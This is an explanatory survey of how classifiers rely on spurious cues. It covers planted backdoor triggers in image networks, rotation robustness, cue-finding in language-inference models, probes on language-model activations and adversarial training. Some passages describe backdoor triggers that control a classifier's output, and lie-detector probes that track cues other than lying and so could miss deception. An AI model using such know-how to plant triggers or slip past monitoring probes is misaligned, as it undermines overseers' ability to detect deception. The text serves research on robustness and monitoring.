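Nobody knows exactly which version of a cue a network has learned from natural photographs. To know which one it is, researchers can plant a cue in the training data. Li, Zhai and colleagues (2020) did this in *Rethinking the Trigger of Backdoor Attack*, using CIFAR-10, a dataset of 32-by-32-pixel colour photographs. They added a 3-by-3 square of black and grey pixels to the same corner of some training pictures, all of which had the same label. Security researchers call such a cue a backdoor trigger because an attacker could use it to control a classifier's output.

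Two convolutional networks gave the planted label 100% of the time when the square appeared in its usual place on test pictures from other classes. When Li, Zhai and colleagues moved the square by two or three pixels, the rate fell below 50%. Making the grey pixels darker also reduced the rate sharply, while making them brighter had no effect. A detector that adds up brightness at particular pixels would behave this way, since brighter pixels only raise its score.

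The networks had thus stored a particular pattern at a particular place, rather than a general concept such as "small square" that would apply equally well three pixels further to the left. A person who noticed the square in the training pictures would probably describe the rule as "pictures with a square get this label", but most squares would not make the networks give that label.

Editing the whole picture gave further evidence. The cue here was a black and white square. The table shows how often two networks gave the planted label and how often they labelled ordinary test pictures correctly.

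| Edit to the test picture | Planted label, VGG-19 | Planted label, ResNet-34 | Ordinary accuracy, VGG-19 | Ordinary accuracy, ResNet-34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 91.9% | 94.1% |
| Mirrored left to right | 1.1% | 0.8% | 91.0% | 93.6% |
| Shrunk by 4 pixels and placed at random on black | 1.6% | 1.5% | 87.6% | 91.4% |

Mirroring the picture moved the square to the opposite corner and almost eliminated the response, but lowered ordinary accuracy by less than one percentage point. The response to a symmetrical pattern, which looks the same after mirroring, barely changed (95.6% before and 95.7% after in VGG-19). Mirroring therefore disables a planted cue only if it changes what appears where the classifier learned to find the cue.

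Edits that left the square in place hardly affected the response. In the ResNet-34, random noise reduced ordinary accuracy from 94.1% to 36.4%, but the response to the square stayed at 100%. It also stayed at 100% under random changes of hue, contrast, brightness and saturation. This is compatible with the effect of darkening the grey square, because the colour changes were mild and the white pixels were already brighter. One kind of edit can therefore greatly weaken the response to a cue, while another affects it much less than it affects recognition of the object.

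Another experiment varied the square during training by randomly mirroring the pictures that carried it and shrinking them by up to four pixels. The network's response to the square then stayed at 100% when the pictures were mirrored or shrunk by two or four pixels, but fell sharply when they were shrunk by more than four.

This also held for photographs of printed pictures, in which distance and camera angle change the square's size and position. In the few examples in *Backdoor Attack in the Physical World* (Li, Zhai and colleagues, 2021), the network trained on varied squares kept giving the planted label, while the network trained on a fixed square did not.

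Maps of which pixels most affected the score suggest that when a network no longer responds to the square, it relies mostly on the object instead. With the square in its learned place, the most influential pixels lay on the square. After Li, Zhai and colleagues shrank and moved the picture, the most influential pixels lay mostly on the object, and the network gave the object's label again. In the network trained on varied squares, the most influential pixels stayed on the square.

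Natural cues usually vary in the training data, as the watermarks in ImageNet's carton images do. This may explain why networks also responded to the ImageNet-W watermark, although its text was different. When a cue has a fixed form in training, a classifier's failure to respond to an altered version is only weak evidence that it ignores the cue. For example, if an experimenter pastes a hospital tag three pixels from its usual position and the predicted class does not change, the classifier may still rely completely on the tag in its usual place.

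### Turning or shifting the whole picture

Most rotation experiments turn the object, either by itself or with the whole picture, rather than turning only the cue, such as the lake behind an upright mallard. Turning the object also tests classifiers that use no spurious cue.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, rotated pictures by up to 30 degrees and shifted them by up to about 10% of their width and height. They tried 775 combinations of angle and shift on each picture, and counted the network as right only if it classified all 775 versions correctly. They also measured accuracy after a single random change and after the worst of ten random changes.

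| Pictures | Unedited | One random change | Worst of 10 | Worst of 775 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | 99.3% | 94.2% | 73.3% | 26.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 92.6% | 60.9% | 20.1% | 2.8% |
| ImageNet | 76.0% | 63.4% | 47.8% | 31.4% |

As with the search for the worst background, the result depends heavily on the number of attempts. The failures on digits are the most informative, because digits have no background the network could have relied on. People can easily read a 4 tilted by 30 degrees.

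Rotating a picture inside a fixed frame cuts off its corners, which might remove part of the object. To avoid this, Engstrom and colleagues placed the pictures on a larger black canvas and trained new networks on that format. Worst-case accuracy on ImageNet was even lower, at 15.4%.

Flip distance is a poor guide to these failures because even a slight rotation, like a new background, is a large change in pixels. Adversarial training with an ℓ∞ budget did not help, and on the digits it lowered worst-case accuracy from 26.0% to 1.2%. A search that followed the gradient with respect to angle and shift missed many failures. It left accuracy on ImageNet at 63.1%, while the full search reduced it to 31.4%. A network may misclassify a picture at one angle, classify it correctly at a slightly larger one and then misclassify it again as the angle increases.

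Training on randomly rotated and shifted pictures raised worst-case accuracy to 95.8% on the digits and 58.9% on CIFAR-10, but only to 32.9% on ImageNet. Engstrom and colleagues raised it further, to 98%, 82% and 56%, by training on the worst of ten random versions of each picture and then taking a vote among the network's predictions for several slightly changed copies of each test picture. Such training nearly solves the problem for digits because they are simple, but ordinary photographs remain difficult.

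### Familiar objects in strange poses

Rotating a photograph still shows the same side of the object. In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) used three-dimensional computer models that they could turn to show any side. They placed 30 objects related to traffic, such as a school bus and a fire truck, on a plain background to exclude background cues. Inception-v3, an ImageNet classifier, correctly classified 83.2% of the common views, so neither the plain background nor the artificial objects caused much difficulty.

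In random poses, the median accuracy for the 30 objects was 3.1%. This figure overstates the effect of rotation, because the positions were also random and many objects were far from the camera and looked small. Another experiment started from random poses that the network had recognised and changed one property at a time. The smallest change that caused an error was typically about 8 to 10 degrees of rotation, 2 pixels of horizontal movement or a 5.4% change in size. Recognised poses occur in small clusters surrounded by failures, so a random starting pose may already be close to one that fails. The network might tolerate a larger rotation if it started from a normal front view of a bus.

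The network recognised balls, which look much the same from every side, far more accurately than other objects across the range of poses. This supports the view that networks fail because turning an object changes the features they use to recognise it.

Training on random poses had much the same effect as training on varied squares. When Alcorn and colleagues trained AlexNet, an older network, on their 30 objects in random poses, its median error on those objects fell from 99.7% to 6.7%. But it was still wrong 89.2% of the time on seven other objects from the same classes, so little of what it had learned about recognising objects from many sides carried over to them.

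An object's usual pose could itself be considered a spurious cue under the definition used here, since most photographs of school buses show them upright, but a bus on its roof is still a school bus. However, turning a bus over also changes how its other features look. If a network fails on the flipped image, the flip therefore doesn't show whether the network treats "upright" as evidence for a bus or whether its detectors for windows and wheels work only when those parts are upright.

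### Rotation in current models

Multimodal models have improved unevenly in this respect. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (Ollikka, Abbas and Perin, 2024) found that people recognised objects in these poses well, while standard image networks, GPT-4 and Claude 3.5 often failed. Gemini 1.5, however, was highly robust. When people saw the pictures only briefly, their accuracy fell to the level of the networks, which suggests that people need extra time to process unusual poses.

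*VLM-RobustBench* tested nine more recent models. Flipping the images vertically reduced their accuracy on MMBench more than 39 of 42 other severe distortions did, including strong noise and compression. As with inverted colours, some of the loss may come from the questions, because mirrored text is hard to read and "above" becomes "below".

Qiu, Meurer and colleagues (2026), in *Semantic Richness or Geometric Reasoning?*, asked models whether one picture could be a rotated version of another. GPT-5.2 recognised 99.0% of the matching pairs of photographs, but only 84.8% of the pairs of sketches and 70.2% of the pairs of handwritten characters from 50 scripts. For Gemini 2.5 Pro, the figures were 85.3%, 73.2% and 55.1%. The openly available Qwen3-VL-30B recognised only 29.2% of the matching pairs of photographs, although it never matched two different photographs.

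Qiu and colleagues attribute the differences to familiarity, arguing that models recognise what a picture shows instead of comparing shapes. The drop from photographs to sketches fits this explanation, but GPT-5.2's results on characters do not. Across matching and non-matching pairs, it was right on 75.6% of pairs from the 50 scripts, many of them rare, and 74.3% of pairs of printed English letters. It did worst on handwritten English, at 67.8%. The task also differs from classification, because a model may recognise a guitar in both pictures and still answer "no" when asked whether rotation turns one into the other. The models did better when Qiu and colleagues asked whether both pictures contained the same object.

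*Rotated, but How Far?* (2026) found that nine openly available models were right 84.2% of the time, on average, about whether an object had turned, but did little better than guessing when asked how far. These results measure how well models reason about rotation, not how often rotation changes the label they assign.

Part of the weakness lies in the components that process images. *What DINO saw* (2026) trained a linear probe on internal activations from DINOv2, a widely used image network, to mark which object each part of a photograph belongs to. On a scale where 1 is a perfect overlap with the true outlines, the probe scored 0.762 on normal photographs and 0.760 on photographs shifted so that whatever left one side re-entered on the other. It scored 0.456 after a quarter turn and 0.476 when the photographs were upside down. Rotation probably lowered the score more than shifting did because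 photographs show objects in many positions but mostly upright.

*Which Way Is Up?* (2026) reports that rotated photographs also make current models for 3D scene reconstruction perform worse. It tests using another program to estimate which way is up and turn the photograph upright before the unchanged model processes it. This can correct for a tilted camera, but not for an overturned bus on a level road.

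### Which edits separate the two kinds of detector

An edit can distinguish a detector that relies on the cue from one that relies on the object only if it changes the cue and leaves the object recognisable to the network. Whether it does so depends largely on what varied in training. Mirroring is a good test for the planted square because the square was always in the same corner, while cats and trucks faced both ways. Rotating the image by 90 degrees is a poor test because neither the cue nor the object appeared on its side in training.

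| Edit | Detector that follows the cue | Object-based detector |
|---|---|---|
| Reverse the colour of a digit | Flips | Keeps its label |
| Mirror a picture with a square in one corner | Usually flips | Usually keeps its label |
| Turn the whole picture | May flip | May flip |
| Turn only the object | Keeps its label | May flip |

The last row may be surprising for a robustness test, because the detector that relies on the object is the one that fails. In the earlier invented example, an upright mallard contributed +2 to the score and the lake +1.5. Suppose that turning the mallard upside down changes its contribution to −0.5. An object-based detector now has a score of −0.5 and changes its answer, while a detector that also uses the lake has a score of 1 and still answers "waterbird". A pure background detector would not react, because the lake has not changed. An unchanged answer after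 the object is turned is therefore no evidence that a classifier relies on the object. To test whether it does, the experimenter has to repeat the turn with the lake removed or replaced by a forest.

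## Changing the cue in text classifiers and in probes of language models

A text classifier assigns a label, such as "toxic" or "not toxic", to a passage. The cue it relies on may be a single word, the language of the passage, or a format such as a bulleted list. To change the cue, an experimenter replaces the word, translates the passage or rewrites the list as sentences, while keeping the correct label the same.

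Changing a cue is harder in text than in a picture, because the words that carry the cue usually carry some of the meaning too. An experimenter can repaint the lake behind a bird without changing the bird. There is also no good measure of how large a text edit is. Deleting "not" changes one word and reverses the meaning of a sentence, while translating the sentence into Spanish changes every word and keeps the meaning. The norms used for pictures don't work well for text, because a pixel can be made slightly brighter but a word can't be moved slightly from "lake" towards "forest". An attacker could slightly change the list of numbers that a network uses to represent each word, but most of the resulting lists would not correspond to any word. Researchers therefore often define a small edit by what it preserves. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) defines a minimal edit as one that removes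 the cue, keeps the correct label and changes as little else as possible.

### Sentences that share their words

In natural language inference, a classifier decides whether one sentence, the premise, implies another, the hypothesis (entailment), rules it out (contradiction) or does neither (neutral). In MultiNLI, a large collection of such pairs, pairs whose sentences share many words are more often entailments, so a classifier can label many pairs correctly by counting shared words.

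McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen built the test set HANS in 2019 to show whether a model relies on this rule. In every pair, the hypothesis uses only words from the premise, but in half of the pairs the premise does not imply the hypothesis. The table gives invented examples of the three kinds of misleading pair, with the accuracy that Ravuru and Srivastava measured for BERT and RoBERTa, two older language models trained on MultiNLI.

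| Shared words | Premise | Hypothesis | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same words in another order | The nurse thanked the driver. | The driver thanked the nurse. | 9.5% | 80.5% |
| An unbroken stretch of the premise | The driver near the nurse waved. | The nurse waved. | 1.4% | 30.2% |
| A complete clause of the premise | If the nurse waved, the driver stopped. | The nurse waved. | 5.3% | 40.7% |

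When the premise did imply the hypothesis, both models were right more than 97% of the time. BERT thus answered "entailment" to almost everything. It scored 84.6% on ordinary MultiNLI pairs but 52.4% overall on HANS, close to guessing. As on Waterbirds, this failure did not show in the average accuracy. RoBERTa did much better, particularly when only the word order differed, so models trained on the same data can rely on a cue to different degrees.

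### Finding the cues in a text classifier

HANS tests a rule that its makers already suspected. UNMASK looks for cues that nobody has named in advance, in four steps:

1. OpenAI's GPT-4o read 5,000 MultiNLI training pairs in batches, without their labels, and proposed surface patterns. It wrote each pattern as a short program that returns true or false, such as "the sentences share more than two words".
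2. Ravuru and Srivastava removed duplicates and faulty programs, which left 172 of the 625 proposals. They then tested whether each pattern went with a particular label, repeated the test on held-out pairs, and kept the ten patterns with the highest scores.
3. They looked at pairs that contained the pattern but had a different correct label. A classifier that relies on the pattern should give the associated label more often here than on pairs without the pattern.
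4. GPT-4o rewrote pairs to remove the pattern. The program checked that the pattern was gone, and a second language model, Qwen3-32B, judged the label of the new pair without seeing the intended one.

The fourth step measures the change in the classifier's probability for the associated label:

Δp = p(label | edited pair) − p(label | original pair).

A pattern counted as a cue the classifier used if this probability fell by more than 3 percentage points on average and a statistical test supported the fall. All ten patterns passed the third step for both classifiers. The edits then confirmed nine for BERT and six for RoBERTa. The table shows six of the ten.

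| Pattern | Associated label | Share of pairs with the pattern that have this label | Average Δp, in points | Used by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than two shared words | Entailment | 39% | −15.0 | Both |
| More than half of the words shared | Entailment | 54% | −13.2 | Both |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 60% | −11.1 | Both |
| Negation word in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 53% | −7.9 | Both |
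| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 72% | −6.8 | BERT |
| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 83% | −7.4 | Neither |

These are changes in probability, and Ravuru and Srivastava do not report how often the label flipped. An average fall of 15 points could mean that every pair dropped from 95% to 80% with no flips, or that about one pair in seven flipped from near certainty and the rest did not change.

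The first pattern is a weak predictor, since a third of the pairs are entailments anyway, yet removing it had the largest effect. That effect probably reflects shared words in general. GPT-4o usually removed several patterns from a pair at once, so each Δp is an upper limit on what one pattern contributes.

Ravuru and Srivastava take the last row as evidence that a strong association in the data does not guarantee that a classifier uses it. RoBERTa's results support this, but the last row is poor evidence for it. The pattern in that row failed a statistical test based on only 27 different pairs, and its average fall was larger than those of two patterns that passed the test for BERT.

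The size of the effects is also uncertain. When a person checked 50 of the edited MultiNLI pairs, five no longer clearly had their original label, for instance because "never" had become "rarely". Correct responses to such changes could alone lower the average probability by up to 10 points, more than several of the effects in the table. The classifiers had also been trained on the original pairs but not on the edited ones. A placebo edit that reworded the pair but kept the pattern would have measured both problems.

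An experiment on film reviews comes close to such a control. The patterns were words such as "excellent", which GPT-4o was told to remove while keeping the review positive. BERT's probability fell on average by 0.3 points on single sentences and 0.7 points on full reviews, and none of the 13 patterns tested counted as used. Rewording a text therefore does not always change the output much, although a review usually contains more evidence of its label than a pair of sentences does.

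An edit can also remove a pattern without removing what a reader would call the cue. One hypothesis originally stated that temples in Nepal may not take the pagoda form because "no one knows" the style. The edited version instead uses "cannot" and "unknown", which are not on the program's list of 21 negation words. The negation therefore counts as removed, but the sentence is as negative as before. The test shows how BERT responds to certain words, much as moving the square in the corner showed how a network responded to certain pixels.

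The effects were far larger on CivilComments, a collection of online comments labelled toxic or not. Removing any one of ten patterns lowered BERT's probability for "toxic" by 24 to 67 points. Six of the patterns contained names of religious, racial or other groups, and removing religious words lowered the probability by 43 points. In a stricter test that removed one pattern and kept the others, nine of the ten still passed for BERT. Removing insults such as "idiot" had the largest effect, 67 points, but insults are a doubtful example of a spurious cue because they are often what makes a comment toxic.

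RoBERTa did better than BERT on HANS but worse on the comments, where its worst-group accuracy was 55.7%, compared with BERT's 59.0%. Retraining the last layer on balanced groups, the method that Kirichenko and colleagues used on Waterbirds, raised both figures to about 72%. This retraining did not help on HANS. The best method there for BERT, which trains the classifier alongside a second model that sees only the cues, raised its accuracy from 52.4% to 65.0%.

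### Two features that always coincide

MultiNLI contains many exceptions to its cues. In a 2026 study, researchers used training data with no exceptions, so that two features always occurred together, to find out which one a classifier would use. In one experiment, they trained a classifier built on Qwen3-1.7B, a small language model, to separate Spanish code from English prose. When they tested it on Spanish prose and English code, it sorted the passages by language.

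The training labels were neutral letters, X and Y, and both features predicted them perfectly, so language is a spurious cue only if the goal was to detect code.

The researchers repeated the experiment with 37 features, each with two values. The features included surface marks (capital letters throughout), style (formal or casual), structure (a story or an explanation) and content (medical or not). Some described behaviour that developers want to detect, such as lying and sycophancy, which here means going along with a user's false claim. The researchers built 663 pairs from these features and trained on each pair in both directions, which gave 1,326 contests. For instance, the reverse of the first example is English code against Spanish prose. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote most of the passages, using the same topics for both classes, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked that they had the right features.

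The researchers compared a fine-tuned language model with linear probes. Fine-tuning adjusts all the model's parameters until it gives the right letter. A linear probe is a linear classifier trained on the unchanged model's internal activations, the numbers it computes as it reads the passage. The main probe used the average of these activations over the whole passage.

To score a contest between features A and B, the researchers averaged the classifier's log-odds in favour of A over the two kinds of mismatched passage. They found that a single number per feature, its strength s, predicted these scores well:

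score of A against B ≈ s(A) − s(B).

These strengths work like Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two ratings gives the expected result. The researchers predicted each pair's winner from strengths fitted to all the other pairs, and were right for 92.4% of pairs with fine-tuning and 96.5% with probes. Passage length alone predicted the winner for 53% of pairs. When A beat B and B beat C, A also beat C 98.4% of the time with fine-tuning and 99.7% with probes. Scimeca and colleagues found a similar order among four visual cues.

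Language and leetspeak, which replaces letters with similar-looking digits, were among the strongest features, while lying, harmful advice and sycophancy were among the weakest. In one example, a classifier could have learned either emotional tone or lying. When given a flatly written passage about tides in which every sentence was false, it labelled the passage "not emotional" with odds of about 270 to 1. A developer who collected lies that all happened to be emotional could therefore end up with a classifier that detects emotion instead of lying.

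Making the weaker feature more intense, for example by turning every sentence into a blatant lie, moved the fine-tuned classifiers' log-odds towards it by an average of 3.7. This changed the winner in 58% of close contests, but not in lopsided ones. Hermann and colleagues saw a similar effect when they enlarged the bird in Waterbirds. The average shift for probes was only 0.22, and the winner changed in one of 663 contests.

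The researchers also named the intended feature in the prompt, for example by telling the model to classify passages only by how many specific figures they contained. In the large majority of cases, this made fine-tuned classifiers rely more on the named feature. They relied less on some of the strongest features when these were named, as their reliance on them was already high. Probes barely changed, even though the instruction came before the passage, because it hardly affected the activations they used.

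With a larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, lying and the other safety-related features became stronger under fine-tuning, especially harmful advice. Naming the intended feature also worked well with this model, even for lying. Probes again improved less.

Adding exceptions to the training data also helped. The researchers added one of the two mismatched combinations, labelled by the weaker feature, and tested on the other. The classifier then followed the weaker feature in 69% of cases. It usually failed to do so when the original gap in strength was more than about 12.7, and most of these failures involved behaviours such as lying. When the researchers added only a few exceptions, the number of exceptions mattered more than their share of the training data. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's analysis, by contrast, the share of exceptions determines where the weight on the cue settles.

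A single strength score per feature does not fully explain which feature the fine-tuned model follows. The model followed mood when it was trained to separate confident, happy passages from hedged, sad ones, but it followed confidence when the pairing was confident and sad against hedged and happy. When two features were almost equally strong, about 40% of fine-tuning runs produced a classifier that gave the same letter to nearly every passage.

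An automated AI system did much of the work, and the researchers did not review the code in detail. They think it more likely than not that at least one conclusion is wrong, but give the overall story about an 80% chance of being correct. They worry most about the generated passages, which they only spot-checked. The order of the features held in four other language models, almost exactly for probes and somewhat less closely for fine-tuning.

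### Probes as detectors

Developers are interested in linear probes because they take little compute to train and can monitor a model while it runs. A probe for lying would be particularly useful, but lying is one of the weak features. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) found signs that existing probes rely on something other than lying. On one role-play test, most earlier probes had an AUROC between 0.86 and 0.94. AUROC is the chance that a probe ranks a random lie and a random true statement in the right order, so guessing gives 0.5. In a test of whether the probes tracked compliance instead of truth, all scored below chance except one whose results were consistently reversed. A probe that simply could not detect lies would score about 0.5, so a lower score suggests that it relied on a cue whose link to lying had reversed.

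Some probes use more than the surface of the text. *Structured but Silent* (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.1 8B to identify which capabilities a user's request calls for, and tested them on 220 requests with misleading wording. The probes were right 79% of the time on the property that the wording was meant to disguise, compared with about 62% for simple classifiers that used only the words. The probes therefore used information that those classifiers missed, but that information could still include cues that nobody tested.

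A short calculation explains why a probe may follow the wrong feature. Suppose that changing feature A shifts the average activations by a vector a, and changing feature B shifts them by b. In training the features change together, so the averages of the two classes differ by a + b, and a simple probe uses this difference as its weights. A passage in which A points to the first class and B to the second lies at (a − b)/2 from the midpoint. Its score is

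(a + b)·(a − b)/2 = (‖a‖² − ‖b‖²)/2,

where ‖a‖ is the length of the vector. If the lengths are 3 and 2, the score is 2.5 in favour of A. The probe follows whichever feature moves the activations further, which is one form of the availability discussed earlier. The calculation is exact only for a probe that picks the class with the nearer average, but the strengths measured for probes matched it closely.

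A cue's effect on the activations was a much worse predictor for fine-tuned classifiers than for probes. Some marks that occur only once in a passage, such as a random string of characters, influenced the fine-tuned classifiers far more than their effect on the activations suggested. The cue that misleads a probe may therefore not be the one that misleads a fine-tuned version of the same model.

### Whitening the activations

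If a feature wins because it moves the activations further, rescaling them should weaken it. Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026), in *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, tested this idea. Training a probe usually includes a penalty on the sum of its squared weights. To add an amount c to the score, a feature whose values have a spread (standard deviation) of s needs a weight of c/s, which costs

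(c/s)² = c²/s².

A classifier therefore needs 25 times less squared weight to use a cue with a spread of 5 than to use a core feature with a spread of 1. The cue at ±6 dominated the most robust linear bird detector for the same reason.

Whitening removes the advantage of directions with a large spread. It finds uncorrelated directions in the activations and divides each by its spread, so that all have the same spread. It requires no labels for the cue, or even knowledge that the cue exists. Standardisation, a common step that rescales each activation separately, is not enough, because many correlated activations can still add up to a direction with a large spread.

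Holstege and colleagues prove a result for artificial data with one core feature, one cue and a great deal of noise. The core feature averages +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a spread of σ around those values. The cue has the same form but can be on any scale, and it agrees with the label in a share κ of the examples. With ρ = 2κ − 1 and ζ = 1 + σ², the whitened probe's typical score receives these contributions in large samples:

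core feature: (ζ − ρ²)/(ζ² − ρ²), cue: ρσ²/(ζ² − ρ²).

Neither formula includes the cue's scale. With σ = 0.1 and a cue that is right 90% of the time, the core feature contributes 0.97 and the cue 0.02. But as exceptions to the cue disappear and ρ approaches 1, both contributions approach 0.50. Whitening can remove the advantage of scale, but the data must contain exceptions to show that the core feature is the better predictor, and data like the Spanish code and English prose contains none.

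Whitening the last-layer activations of a ResNet-50 raised the probe's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds by 13.5 points compared with no rescaling, and by 23.6 points compared with standardisation. It also significantly improved results on CelebA, where the task is to recognise blond hair in face photographs and the cue is gender. On MultiNLI, the only text benchmark in the study, the change was not significant. The results were similar with DeBERTa-v3, a newer language model, in place of BERT.

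The whitened probe on MultiNLI shifted towards directions with a smaller spread, as intended, but its accuracy on the worst group stayed about the same. Holstege and colleagues suggest that negation words may not lie along the directions with the largest spread, and that a classifier may need these words to judge entailment.

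## When reliance on a cue makes a classifier harder to attack

Shah and colleagues' networks were easy to attack because they relied on one simple feature. But experiments have mostly found that training a classifier to withstand attacks makes it rely more on backgrounds and watermarks, and in some of them a strong cue made the classifier harder to attack. These results conflict with the common claim that classifiers in general are vulnerable because they rely on spurious correlations that an attacker can manipulate. If that were right, the training should also have made them rely less on such cues.

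### Useful features that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that adversarial perturbations work by changing features that really do predict the label. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture into a number, rescaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. With labels y of +1 and −1, a feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

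usefulness = E[y·f(x)] > 0.

It is robustly useful if this still holds after an attacker has made the worst allowed change δ to every picture:

robust usefulness = E[min over allowed δ of y·f(x + δ)] > 0.

A feature that passes only the first test is useful but non-robust. Ordinary training takes no account of the second test, so the network uses any feature that lowers the loss. Adversarial training minimises a different quantity, the loss after the worst allowed change:

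E[max over allowed δ of loss(x + δ, y)].

Adversarial training alternates between an attack and an update. For each batch of pictures, projected gradient descent (PGD) takes a few steps in the direction that raises the loss, pulling each picture back inside the attacker's budget after every step. The training procedure then adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss on the changed pictures. A feature that the attacker can reverse no longer helps lower the loss, so training pushes the network away from using it.

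### Training on pictures that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues tested whether non-robust features carry real information by building training sets in which almost every label looks wrong. For each picture, they chose a target label, added a small perturbation that made an ordinary network give that label, and relabelled the picture to match. A picture of a dog with faint noise added might now have the label "cat". They then trained a new network on these pictures and tested it on unedited pictures with the correct labels.

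| Training set | Accuracy on CIFAR-10 | Accuracy on Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original pictures and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Perturbed, target label chosen at random | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Perturbed, same target label for the whole class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet is a simplified version of ImageNet. Random guessing would give 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10, so the perturbations must have contained information that also applies to unedited pictures.

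Goh (2019) replied in *Robust Feature Leakage* that some of this information could come from robust features. In their published answer, Ilyas and colleagues illustrate the problem with a feature that is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. An attacker who can change it by only 0.1 cannot reverse its sign, so the feature is robust. Random relabelling removes its link to the labels, but the perturbation moves it by 0.1 towards each picture's new label. This creates a weak link that a network can learn, and the feature has its full strength again in the unedited test pictures.

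To measure the effect, Goh took ten features from a robust linear classifier and trained another linear classifier on these features alone, using the randomly relabelled pictures. It classified 23.5% of the CIFAR-10 test pictures correctly. Goh concludes that robust features can account for at least 23.5 of the 88 percentage points of accuracy in this experiment. However, 88% is the figure for Restricted ImageNet in Ilyas and colleagues' table, and the figure for CIFAR-10 is 63.3%. Robust features could therefore explain a larger share of the accuracy than Goh's comparison suggests, although guessing would account for 10 of the 23.5 points. The 23.5% figure is also a weak lower bound, because a network can extract more from the pictures than a linear classifier can.

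The experiment with one target label per class avoids this problem. If every dog has the label "cat", the shape of a dog consistently predicts the wrong label, and a network that learned from shapes would do worse than guessing on normal pictures. Goh's classifier did, scoring 6.81%, while Ilyas and colleagues' network reached 43.7%. Goh accepts that most of the latter accuracy plausibly comes from non-robust features.

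Ilyas and colleagues also tried to remove the non-robust features. For each training picture, they altered an unrelated picture until an adversarially trained network had nearly the same internal activations for both. Ordinary training on the altered pictures produced a network with good accuracy both with and without an attack. When they used an ordinary network to make the pictures, the resulting classifier was accurate but had almost no robustness. A classifier's vulnerability to attack therefore depends partly on which features its training data contain.

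They do not claim that every adversarial example works this way. They mention that Preetum Nakkiran constructed perturbations that fool a network but don't help a new network trained on them to classify unedited pictures.

### Faint patterns and visible backgrounds

*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) says that non-robust features look like noise to people. It also questions how useful they are, since a network should be able to learn good general representations from truly useful features alone. A faint pattern that occurs in pictures of dogs is not part of what makes an animal a dog, so it is a spurious cue, like the lake behind a mallard. But an attacker can reverse the pattern with a tiny change to the image and would need a very large one to change the lake.

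A formula from another reply, *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features* (Goh, 2019), makes the difference clear. For a linear feature with weights a,

robust usefulness = usefulness − ε‖a‖∗/s,

where ε is the attacker's budget, ‖a‖∗ is the dual norm of the weights and s is the typical size of the feature before rescaling. The table applies this to three invented features with a budget of 0.2. Each consists of a single input value, so its dual norm is 1 whichever norm limits the attacker.

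| Feature | Value before rescaling | Usefulness | Robust usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint pattern | ±0.1, with a spread of 0.02 | 0.98 | −0.98 |
| Shape of the bill | ±1, with a spread of 0.5 | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| Background | ±6, misleading in 5% of pictures | 0.90 | 0.87 |

The faint pattern is the most useful of the three features until someone attacks it. The background is the most robust, even though it is spurious. Adversarial training would reduce a network's reliance on the pattern but would do little to reduce its reliance on the background.

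Goh also uses the formula to show a weakness in Ilyas and colleagues' definition. Adding a useless, easily changed feature to a robust one can produce a combination that counts as useful and non-robust, even though all its useful information comes from the robust part. The experiment with one target label per class rules this out as an explanation of the results, because the perturbations would then have reversed only the useless part, and the network would have learned to connect the robust part with the wrong label.

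### What an attacker does to a linear model

Moayeri, Banihashem and Feizi (2022), in *Explicit Tradeoffs between Adversarial and Natural Distributional Robustness*, studied how adversarial training affects reliance on larger cues. They began with a linear model that predicts a number Y instead of a label, so the quantity of interest is the size of its error. The number depends only on the core features:

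Y = θ°·X + W,

where X contains all the features, W is random noise, and the true weights θ° are zero for every spurious feature. The spurious features are correlated with the core ones, but add no information once the core features are known. All the variables are normally distributed.

A model with weights θ makes the error e = Y − θ·X. An attacker with budget ε can change the prediction by at most ε‖θ‖q, where ‖θ‖q is the dual norm of the weights. Pushing the error away from zero increases its size to |e| + ε‖θ‖q. The average squared error is then

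σ² + 2ε‖θ‖q·E|e| + ε²‖θ‖q²,

where σ² is the average squared error without an attack. For a normally distributed error, E|e| = c₁σ, with c₁ = √(2/π) ≈ 0.80. Setting c₂ = 1 − c₁² ≈ 0.36 gives Moayeri and colleagues' formula for the adversarial loss:

L = c₂σ² + (c₁σ + ε‖θ‖q)².

Without an attacker, L equals σ² and the true weights are best. An attacker can make weights with a smaller dual norm better, even though their ordinary error is larger.

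Spreading the weight over more features reduces the dual norm for an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker, but it does not help against an ℓ∞ attacker, who can change every feature at once.

In this example with invented numbers, there is one core feature and one cue, each with a spread of 1, and their correlation is 0.9. The number to predict is the core feature plus noise with a spread of 0.1. The attacker's budget is 0.5. The table compares the loss of a model that uses only the core feature with the loss of one that weights the core feature 0.6 and the cue 0.4.

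| Attacker | Core feature only | Core feature and cue |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| ℓ1 | 0.34 | 0.23 |
| ℓ2 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| ℓ∞ | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| ℓ∞, cue values three times as large | 0.34 | 0.30 |

Using the cue makes the predictions worse when nobody attacks, but helps against an ℓ1 or ℓ2 attacker. Against an ℓ∞ attacker, it helps only in the last row. If the cue's values are three times as large, a weight of 0.4/3 has the same effect on the prediction as 0.4 did before. The attacker's budget stays the same, so changing the cue by 0.5 now shifts the prediction by a third as much.

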